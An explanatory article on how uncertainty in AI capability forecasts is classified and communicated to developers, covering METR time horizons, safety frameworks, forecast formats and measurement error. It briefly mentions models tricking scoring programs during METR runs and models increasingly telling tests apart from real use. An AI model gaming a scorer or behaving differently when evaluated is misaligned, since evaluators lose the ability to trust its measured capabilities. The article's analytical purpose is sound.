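# Uncertainty in AI capability forecasts: how it is classified and communicated to developers

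## What a capability forecast says and how developers use it

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of when AI systems will be able to do a specified task, or of how capable they will be by a given date, with some indication of how sure the forecaster is. The task may be broad, such as replacing a company's programmers, or narrow, such as carrying out one kind of cyberattack without human help. Governments, investors and researchers use these forecasts, as do developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Timing matters to developers because a safeguard that takes a year to build is of little use if it is ready six months after the model that needs it.

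Capability forecasts are uncertain for several reasons. A test may be noisy or may not measure the ability people care about. A trend may change. Experts may disagree about the same evidence. Forecasters and developers have no common way to classify these sources of uncertainty, though they share a few terms.

### Tests, thresholds and safety frameworks

An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare models. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, built one of the best-known benchmarks, which has 228 software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR also timed software engineers on the tasks. METR used these times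 to report each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-4, from 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities range from narrow tests to elaborate simulations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests of a single bottleneck, such as whether a model enables novices to carry out a laboratory procedure. It also describes simulations in which novices attempt a long sequence of steps with and without the model, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. Simulations are closer to the event people fear but take far more work.

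Developers need to know in advance how they will respond to a worrying result. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards or further analysis. A safety framework is the published policy that links these thresholds to tests and safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one by November 2025. The frameworks follow an "if-then" logic: if a measured indicator of risk reaches a set level, then safeguards must reach a matching level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that the law now relies on these documents. California requires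 large developers to publish them and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, sets a threshold that a model crosses when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must tighten its protection against theft before it develops such a model. Before releasing one, it must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking functions.

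### Three forms of forecast

A forecaster can specify a capability and estimate when AI will reach it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

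A forecaster can also fix the date and predict the capability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed little invention. At a 90% success rate, the forecast was something more like hours or days. A capability forecast therefore gives a developer very little information if it leaves out the kind of task and the success rate.

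The remaining form gives the probability that a specified capability will exist by a specified date. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a model that gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035.

A single probability distribution contains all of these kinds of claim. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted a line to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 129 days since 2023. They then resampled the models 10,000 times and fitted a new line each time. Together, the lines give a range of possible capabilities for any date and a range of possible dates for any capability. The share of lines that have reached a capability by a given date is the probability that models will have it by then.

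A rough version needs only a calculator. The longest horizon in the series, for a model from April 2026, is 17.4 hours. A working month is 167 hours, so getting there takes log₂(167 ÷ 17.4), or about 3.3, doublings. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 102 to 154 days. (A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples. The wider it is, the less the data settle.) The two ends of that interval and the central estimate give these results:

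| Doubling time | Time horizon in April 2027 | Month in which the horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 102 days | 208 hours | March 2027 |
| 129 days | 124 hours | June 2027 |
| 154 days | 90 hours | August 2027 |

The middle column shows the capability forecast for a given date, and the right-hand column shows the date forecast for a given capability. If the doubling time follows a bell curve with those limits, the chance of a 167-hour horizon by April 2027 is about one in ten.

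Percentiles let readers convert between the three readings. The 10th percentile of a distribution is the value with 10% of the probability below it, and the median is the 50th percentile. So "a one in ten chance by April 2027" means the same as "the 10th percentile for the arrival date is April 2027" and "the 90th percentile for the horizon in April 2027 is 167 hours". The median arrival date is June 2027.

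Those ranges are too narrow to plan by because they leave out some sources of error. The calculation treats the 17.4 hours as exact, although METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and it assumes that the trend will continue. Malo and colleagues give similar warnings about their own bands, which reflect variation among the models they selected but not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

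Distributions over dates also tend to be lopsided, which a median doesn't show. The AI Futures Project has pointed out that if progress turns out slow, the remaining probability is spread over many later years, partly because growth in computing power and in the research workforce slows further ahead. One of the group's forecasters thought the August 2026 model was too confident and lowered its estimates of 70% and nearly 90% to 60% and 80%. This change keeps the median before 2030 but almost doubles the chance that Automated Coder arrives after January 2035 or never.

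A forecast's conditions matter as much as its percentiles. The AI Futures Project now makes all its forecasts on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government intervenes to slow it. The project admits that it was previously unclear about this, and that some of its forecasters were already making this assumption while their published materials implied otherwise. The 70% is therefore too high for a developer who expects regulation to slow progress.

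### Has this model crossed, and when will one cross?

The same tests are often relevant to whether an existing model has crossed a threshold and to when a future model will, so these two questions are easy to confuse.

To find out whether an existing model reaches METR's eight-hour hacking threshold, for example, a developer gives it the challenges and looks at the results, and needs the answer before release. To forecast whether future models will reach it, the developer has to reason from trends and expert judgement about systems that nobody has trained yet, early enough to leave time for preparation.

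Assessing even an existing model's capabilities takes considerable judgement, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows. OpenAI treats its tests as proxies for the abilities it worries about. It regards a one-time test result as a lower bound, because better prompting or tools might improve the model's performance. Some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. Staff reach an overall judgement by weighing the scores with other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous behaviour.

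The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The code sorts risks into tiers, which developers commonly define by capability. Signatories must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. METR wrote a form for this estimate, with blanks for the percentage probability of exceeding the current tier within some number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, a justification, the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty.

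That form is the closest thing this field has to a shared forecast format, and it is optional. The code allows either time ranges or probability distributions. If one developer wrote "12 to 24 months" and another supplied a full distribution, a regulator could not compare them, because a range alone doesn't include a probability.

Knowing whether an existing model has crossed a capability threshold only partly helps with forecasting. If it has, the next threshold up becomes the one to forecast. If it has not, it may be just below the threshold or far below it. If the tests are inconclusive, the forecast has no clear starting point.

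Forecasts also differ in whose models they cover. The European code concerns each signatory's own models, while the AI Futures Project defines its milestone by the leading company. A developer a year behind the leader could accept the project's forecast and still predict a later date for its own models.

### Who passes forecasts to whom

Independent evaluators such as METR supply measurements that others use to draw trends. Forecasting groups supply dates and probabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* was a collaboration with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, which runs a survey in which people predict the coming year's progress. Official reports draw on some of this work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its scenarios to 2030. Developers'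 staff also make forecasts, and they know about models the public has not seen.

Some of a developer's staff use forecasts to schedule tests. METR suggests a quick round of evaluation at each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), among other triggers, and a forecast of fast progress is a reason to test more often. Other staff use forecasts to prepare safeguards. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". It was judging a security project against a deadline taken from its own forecast.

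Release decisions come last. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve safety frameworks and found that most leave developers wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development, without clearly specifying who decides or who can veto.

Forecasters also use information from developers. To estimate how much AI is speeding up programming, the AI Futures Project relied partly on an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, in which the average answer was a fourfold speed-up. The European code lets developers base their timelines on aggregate forecasts and surveys. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission met with signatories and discussed pooling forecasts across the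 industry. Pooling would help a developer that sees only its own models, but it would also make it harder to tell whether two forecasts agree because both are right or because both rely on the same survey.

### From a test result to a decision

Using a capability forecast to make a decision involves three steps. Someone infers a model's real ability from a test result, then estimates from that ability when a future capability will arrive, then chooses a course of action based on that date.

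The first link is uncertain because a score comes from a limited set of tasks under artificial conditions, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The second is uncertain because the trend may change. In the same report, they consider a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030. At the third link, a developer has to choose how much risk of being late it will accept, and it cannot settle that choice by measurement.

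In the working-month example, if a model's horizon on real work were half its horizon on the benchmark, reaching 167 hours would take one more doubling, and the central date would slip by 129 days, from June to October 2027. If the doubling time were 154 days instead of 129, the central date would slip by about 80 days. If a safeguard takes twelve months to build, the developer would have had to start in June 2026 to have it ready by the central date, and in March 2026 to have it ready for the fast case, March 2027. The earlier start is a month before the release of the model whose score the calculation starts from.

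## Chance, lack of knowledge and deep uncertainty

A developer that wants a firmer date than June 2027 in the working-month example has to know which of its doubts it can reduce. People attribute aleatory uncertainty (machine-learning researchers usually write "aleatoric") to chance, and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so evidence could reduce it.

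*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), a paper on the models that analysts use to advise governments, uses a coin to explain the difference between chance and lack of knowledge. Someone who knows that a coin is fair knows that it lands heads half the time but still cannot predict the next toss. This is aleatory uncertainty, which the paper calls variability. If the coin is unfair, there is also epistemic uncertainty about how often it lands heads. A thousand tosses would give a close estimate of the frequency, but the result of the next toss would still be uncertain.

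In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) made an older distinction, between odds that people can measure and odds that they cannot. He used "risk" for cases in which people know the spread of outcomes across a group of similar instances, from calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. People can calculate the odds for dice, and fire insurers have records of past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such calculation or records, and has to rely on what Knight called an estimate.

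Most capability forecasts are estimates in this sense, because there is no set of past cases in which AI replaced a company's programmers. Knight thought people could still use numbers in such situations. In his example, a manufacturer forms an opinion about the outcome, judges how far to trust it, and acts on both. Knight argued that when only a single case is at stake, people behave the same way whether or not they can measure the odds. He also noticed that people can group one person's judgements even when they cannot group the events being judged, which is why a forecaster's record matters.

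Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is not the same as the distinction between chance and lack of knowledge. Not knowing how often an unfair coin lands heads is epistemic uncertainty, but a few hundred tosses would turn it into a measurable risk.

### Where the doubt sits in a forecast

Walker and colleagues classify uncertainty about a model's results by its location, level and nature. The location may be the context (what the forecaster chose to include) or the model's form, inputs or parameters (the constants the forecaster fits to past data). Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's form, and parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about its values when the forecaster takes the form as given.

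The level of uncertainty ranges from complete knowledge to total ignorance. With statistical uncertainty, a forecaster can state probabilities. With scenario uncertainty, the forecaster can list plausible outcomes but understands the mechanisms too poorly to say how likely each one is. With recognised ignorance, the forecaster has hardly any basis for listing outcomes. With total ignorance, the forecaster is unaware of what they don't know. Uncertainty can also be classified by its nature, which is variability, lack of knowledge or, often, both.

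Applied to the working-month forecast, the scheme gives something like this:

| Location | Doubt | Level | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Is a 167-hour horizon on software tasks the ability that the developer fears? | Scenario | Lack of knowledge |
| Form of the model | Will the horizon keep doubling at a constant rate? | Scenario | Both |
| Inputs | Was the best model's horizon in April 2026 really 17.4 hours? | Statistical | Lack of knowledge |
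| Inputs | Will developers get the chips they expect? | Scenario | Both |
| Parameters | Is the doubling time 129 days? | Statistical | Lack of knowledge |

The interval of 102 to 154 days covers only the last row. Walker and colleagues warn against reporting only statistical uncertainty, because doing so assumes that the model describes the world fairly well and that the past data resemble future conditions. They proposed their scheme on theoretical grounds and left testing for later. They also admit that people filling it in will not always be able to separate variability from ignorance.

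### Deep uncertainty and known unknowns

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, deals with decisions whose effects last for decades. It defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: which model describes the main forces at work, what probabilities to give the model's variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses nearly the same definition.

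Walker and colleagues' scheme deliberately takes the modeller's point of view and excludes values. The RAND definition includes disagreement about values, so two executives could accept the same forecast in full and still face deep uncertainty because they cannot agree on whether a six-month delay is worthwhile.

Deep uncertainty can include both chance and lack of knowledge. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* traces it to built-in limits on prediction, to people's different views of the problem, and to systems that change before anyone fully understands them. The definition sets no minimum size for a disagreement, so taken literally it covers the AI Futures Project's two internal estimates, 70% and 60%, of the chance of Automated Coder by January 2030. The term is more useful for disagreements such as whether AI progress will level off or accelerate sharply before 2030.

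Some specialists prefer not to predict under these conditions. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. RAND's methods are designed to find plans that do acceptably well across many futures. A developer that has signed the European code cannot fully follow this advice, because the code requires a forecast. Knight's example of the manufacturer suggests that the developer's staff would form a private estimate even without that requirement.

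Risk managers also use the Rumsfeld matrix, named after the American defence secretary who made "known unknowns" famous. It sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used it to classify 210 benchmarks. They found that 170 test only known knowns, which are risks people have already confirmed, such as biased answers. Another 33 look for known unknowns, for example by automatically generating new ways round a model's safeguards. Five deal with unknown knowns, which are problems that one group of researchers has documented but safety testers rarely consider, such as the drop in performance when a model meets data unlike its training data. Only two could reveal unknown unknowns. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

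*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) had already applied the matrix to AI risks. It puts sudden jumps in capability among the known unknowns, because people expect such jumps but have little comparable history. This is reasonable, but the matrix has no category for chance. A fair die is a known known because everybody is aware of it and understands it, yet nobody can predict the roll. The matrix can show a developer which risks its tests miss, but not how wide a forecast's range should be.

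### Four hard cases

Walker and colleagues list technological surprise as a source of variability, which would make the date of an algorithmic breakthrough a matter of chance. Suppose that breakthroughs of a certain size have come at random intervals, once every four years on average. The chance of one in the next year is then 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%. Studying the history more closely would improve the estimate of the rate but would not reveal the date. A researcher who already has the idea, or a colleague who knows about it, would give a different probability, so whether the breakthrough is a matter of chance depends on what the forecaster knows. The rate also depends on which past advances count as breakthroughs, and Knight pointed out that people can always find a class for an event if they are loose enough about what counts as similar.

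The failure of a training run looks more like a matter of chance. If a company makes fifty small runs a year and each has a 10% chance of failing, it can expect about five failures and will seldom see ten. Knight called this kind of grouping consolidation, and it makes the total loss from failures predictable. A company that depends on one very large run a year can't spread its risk this way. Whether a failure counts as chance or lack of knowledge also depends on its cause. Nobody could have predicted the moment a chip would burn out, but a bug is in the code from the start and a careful check might have found it. Once a run has failed, the developer knows, but an outsider may go on treating the failure as a future possibility for months.

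Uncertainty about whether a government will restrict chips involves both lack of knowledge and chance. A well-connected lobbyist might learn that officials are drafting a rule, but nobody can learn the final decision before ministers have made it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no such restrictions, so a developer using them has to account for this risk separately. Suppose a forecast gives a 70% chance of some capability by 2030 without restrictions, and the developer thinks restrictions have a 30% chance of happening and would lower the figure to 40%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40%, or 61%.

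The developer's own decision to slow down fits these categories worst. Lempert and colleagues separate the levers a decision-maker controls from the uncertainties outside its control, and a slowdown is a lever. An outside forecaster can sensibly put a probability on it, but the company's leaders have to choose whether to slow down, and giving their own choice a 20% probability makes little sense as a way to decide.

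The forecast may also affect the developer's choice. Suppose a capability will arrive in 24 months unless the developer pauses, and the developer will pause for six months if its forecasters predict arrival in less than 27 months. Any forecast below 27 months causes a pause and delays arrival to 30 months, while any other forecast leaves arrival at 24 months, so no date they predict can be correct. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, for instance when a forecast of early arrival prompts a rival to spend more and so makes the capability arrive sooner.

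Knight wrote that anyone who acts has to make a "twofold inference", about what would happen without the action and what the action would change. This suggests that the forecasters can make two conditional forecasts, 24 months without a pause and 30 months with one. Both can be right, but whoever checks them later should score only the one whose condition held.

### The case against the pair

Two critiques from 2025 conclude that dividing uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic kinds causes confusion. Both are about machine learning, where researchers use the terms to describe the uncertainty in a trained model's predictions. Much of the criticism applies to forecasts of AI progress, which also come from models fitted to data.

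People who use the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" disagree even about simple examples. Walker and colleagues classify uncertainty about how often an unfair coin lands heads as epistemic. But *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) uses uncertainty about whether a die is loaded as an example of aleatoric uncertainty.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different things. Researchers have applied these two labels to how uncertain a prediction is, how far new data would change that uncertainty, how accurate the prediction is, and how scattered the data are.

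The proposed replacement starts from a decision. Someone chooses an action a without knowing the true value z, and suffers a loss ℓ(a, z). That person's uncertainty, h, is the loss to expect from the best action available on current beliefs:

h = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)]

The reducible part of the uncertainty, h, is its value today minus its average value after unlimited further data. The rest is irreducible. If the loss is the squared error of a point forecast, h is the variance, and a different loss gives a different quantity. How much of h is reducible depends on the loss, how the forecaster learns from data and which data they collect. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a realistic amount would reduce h.

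*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, published in ICLR Blogposts, sets out definitions that contradict each other. In one example, a learner has narrowed the possible explanations to two, one in which an event is certain to happen and one in which it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as it can be if researchers define it by how much the remaining explanations disagree, but close to zero if they define it by how many explanations remain.

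In another of the post's examples, someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, and some error remains however many points they add. People who define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever more data cannot remove would count this error as aleatoric. Others would call it epistemic, because a better kind of model would remove it. A forecaster has the same problem if they assume a constant doubling time when the doubling time is actually getting shorter.

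The post also cites two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who hold that the modeller chooses the labels, and that they merely tell others which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. The post recommends keeping the words as rough labels, if authors immediately say what they mean by them, and recommends that researchers focus on the sources of uncertainty and the task at hand.

That seems the better advice for capability forecasting. Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the pair, but they grant that it is useful to someone deciding what new data to seek, as a developer with a limited research budget has to do. Researchers also still use the two terms and add to them. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) includes both, plus separate classes for not knowing which of several probability distributions applies and for not knowing how far to trust one's own starting beliefs. If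 the pair is kept, the hard cases suggest that anyone who calls an uncertainty reducible should say who could reduce it and by when, because an answer that arrives after the release decision is no use to the person making it.

### Two models, one date

A small calculation can show a developer where evidence would help. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Let T be the time until a capability arrives and M the model of progress that turns out to be right. The law of total variance states that

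Var(T) = E[Var(T | M)] + Var(E[T | M])

E[Var(T | M)] is the average variance within the models, and Var(E[T | M]) is the variance between their means.

Suppose two models are equally likely to be right. The fast one gives a mean of 3 years with a standard deviation of 1, and the slow one a mean of 9 years with a standard deviation of 2. The average variance within the models is (1² + 2²) ÷ 2, or 2.5. The overall mean is 6 years, which is 3 years from each model's mean, so the variance between the models is 3², or 9. The total variance is 11.5, so the standard deviation is about 3.4 years. About 78% of the variance (9 ÷ 11.5) comes from not knowing which model is right.

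Better measurement within each model would therefore achieve little. If the developer halved both models' standard deviations, the total variance would fall from 11.5 to 9.6, and the overall standard deviation from 3.4 years to 3.1. Finding out which model is right would reduce the variance to 2.5 on average, and even a study that picks the right model only 80% of the time would reduce it to about 8.3 on average. So the developer should look for observations on which the two models disagree, such as whether progress over the next year is faster than the slow model allows.

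The six-year mean is a poor date to plan around. If arrival times follow a bell curve within each model, the capability has only about an 8% chance of arriving within a year of that date.

Walker and colleagues point out that good evidence can also make a forecaster less certain. Someone who is 90% sure of the fast model starts with a variance of about 4.5. If a surprising result rightly lowers that confidence to 50%, the variance rises to 11.5.

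The 78% is not a measure of epistemic uncertainty as a whole, because some of the variance within each model comes from uncertainty about parameters, which more data would reduce, and some of the variance between the models may persist until the capability arrives. The equal weights are also estimates in Knight's sense. If one expert gives the fast model an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, their mean dates are 4.2 and 7.8 years away, and the formula cannot be used to determine which expert is right. The formula also fails if there is some chance that the capability never arrives, because the mean is then infinite.

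Variance also gives equal weight to being a year late and being a year early, which few developers would accept for a safeguard. Suppose the loss from each year of lateness is nine times the loss from each year of earliness. The best target is then the 10th percentile of the arrival time, which is 2.2 years away if both models follow bell curves. Learning which model is right would remove about 40% of the expected loss, compared with 78% of the variance. Almost all of that 40% comes from the case where the slow model is right and the target moves from 2.2 years to 6.4. Learning that the fast model is right would move the target only to 1.7 years, because a developer that fears being late is already planning for fast progress.

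## Uncertainty in measuring what a model can do now

The working-month forecast starts from a measured time horizon of 17.4 hours. Measurement uncertainty is doubt about the true value of such a result. It arises because METR runs each model a limited number of times on a limited number of tasks, and knows only roughly how long the tasks take people. For the best models of early 2026, the upper end of METR's 95% interval is more than ten times the lower end. METR publishes its data and its staff have written about the errors, so readers can tell how large most of the errors are.

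### From human timings to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, and in January 2026 METR enlarged the set of tasks used to measure it. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry counts 66 very short tasks, 157 longer tasks from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench collection. The tasks take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours, and METR groups similar ones into 79 families.

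To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience. Typically, about four of them try each task. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their product). If two people finish in four and nine hours and two others give up after eight, METR records the task's length as √(4 × 9), or six hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

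The model then attempts each task several times, within limits on time and the amount of text it may process. METR's results page gives six runs per task, while Barry says eight is typical. METR's staff check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, correct those scores, and count every run as a pass or a fail.

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer:

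p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the slope. With a larger β, the chance of success falls more steeply around that point as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

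Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The slope of its success curve is therefore ln 4 ÷ ln(720 ÷ 70), or about 0.6. This shallow curve gives Opus 4.6 a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 91% at 15 minutes, 66% at four hours and 40% at 24 hours.

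Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a shallow slope can arise even if a model's chance of failing never changes within a task. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate per minute, high for some tasks and low for others. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes then come from those with low failure rates, so the overall curve flattens. Zhao proves that any logistic curve of METR's kind with a slope of 1 or less could come from such a mixture. A failure rate that rises during each task could produce the same curve. The curve therefore cannot support the inference, which some analysts have drawn from shallow slopes, that a model becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task.

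### Resampling tasks and runs

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing data to estimate how much a result would change with different data. METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks from each chosen family, and model runs from each chosen task, in the same way. It then recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

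A few long tasks can change the result a lot. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and never solved the other five. If METR drew 19 times from those 19 tasks with replacement, between two and nine of the draws would land on unsolved tasks about 96% of the time. Opus 4.6 would look capable of nearly anything in the set with two such draws, and much weaker with nine. Drawing whole task families first generally makes the variation larger.

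Running the model more often on the same tasks would reduce the uncertainty much less than adding tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of runs, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would imply if each run were an independent draw.

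This consistency also affects how much people can rely on a model. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who used the same data to calculate the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of passing four runs out of four. On average, that length is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the runs were independent and the slope were 0.6, it would be about 16 times shorter.

### What the published interval leaves out

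The bootstrap covers the choice of tasks and luck in the runs. It treats everything else as exact, including the human times and the shape of the curve. In March 2026, Barry listed the main sources of uncertainty with rough sizes:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately | Yes |
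| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher | No |
| Using only private tasks | Generally within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models | No |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models (0% to 60% is possible) | Perhaps 20% higher (0% to 50% is possible) | No |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear | Unclear | No |

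Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important of these. Most of the omitted sources of uncertainty raise the estimated 50% horizon, so judging by this list alone, METR's central estimates for the best models of early 2026 were more likely too high than too low.

A logistic curve predicts that a model will almost never fail a trivial task, but models occasionally do. The fitted curve has to flatten to allow for those failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the results were now better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The curve also fits poorly in the middle of the range. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post from April 2026, puts Opus 4.6's success rate at 94% on tasks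 of between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, while a curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts 81% to 91%.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code made this worse by mistake. It penalised steep slopes, which flattened every curve a little more. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, although it had not rerun any tasks.

Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the results differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the others, and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models predicted best. Barry's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 with this curve.

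In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian started from the shared slope and relaxed another assumption in METR's formula, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They instead estimated the shape of that relationship from data on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. It was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly increased. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

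The change matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve. The new estimates predicted held-out results better on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curves could have another flat or steep stretch beyond the lengths METR's tasks cover.

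The 80% horizon is much less settled than the 50% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same human length to differ in difficulty and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Barry's alternatives instead lengthened them by up to a factor of two. For Opus 4.6, the two corrections would put the 80% horizon anywhere from 7 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes.

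METR cannot measure time horizons at higher success rates with its current tasks. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, which is more than METR has in total. Faulty tasks would also have to be very rare, because if 2% of tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Public tasks

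About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Barry recalculated the horizons without these tasks. Most models' horizons changed by less than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them, and the model is good in general at making programs run faster or score higher. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to quote the 12-hour figure, because leaving out the public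 tasks would also have been reasonable.

### Human times

People differ a lot in how long they take to complete the same task. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. With four successful attempts instead of one, the factor drops from about 3 to about 1.65.

Errors in human completion times tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. METR has few very long tasks, so a task it lists at 25 hours is more likely to be a 15-hour task whose length was overestimated than a 40-hour task whose length was underestimated. If a model passes half of such tasks, its measured time horizon is then longer than its true one.

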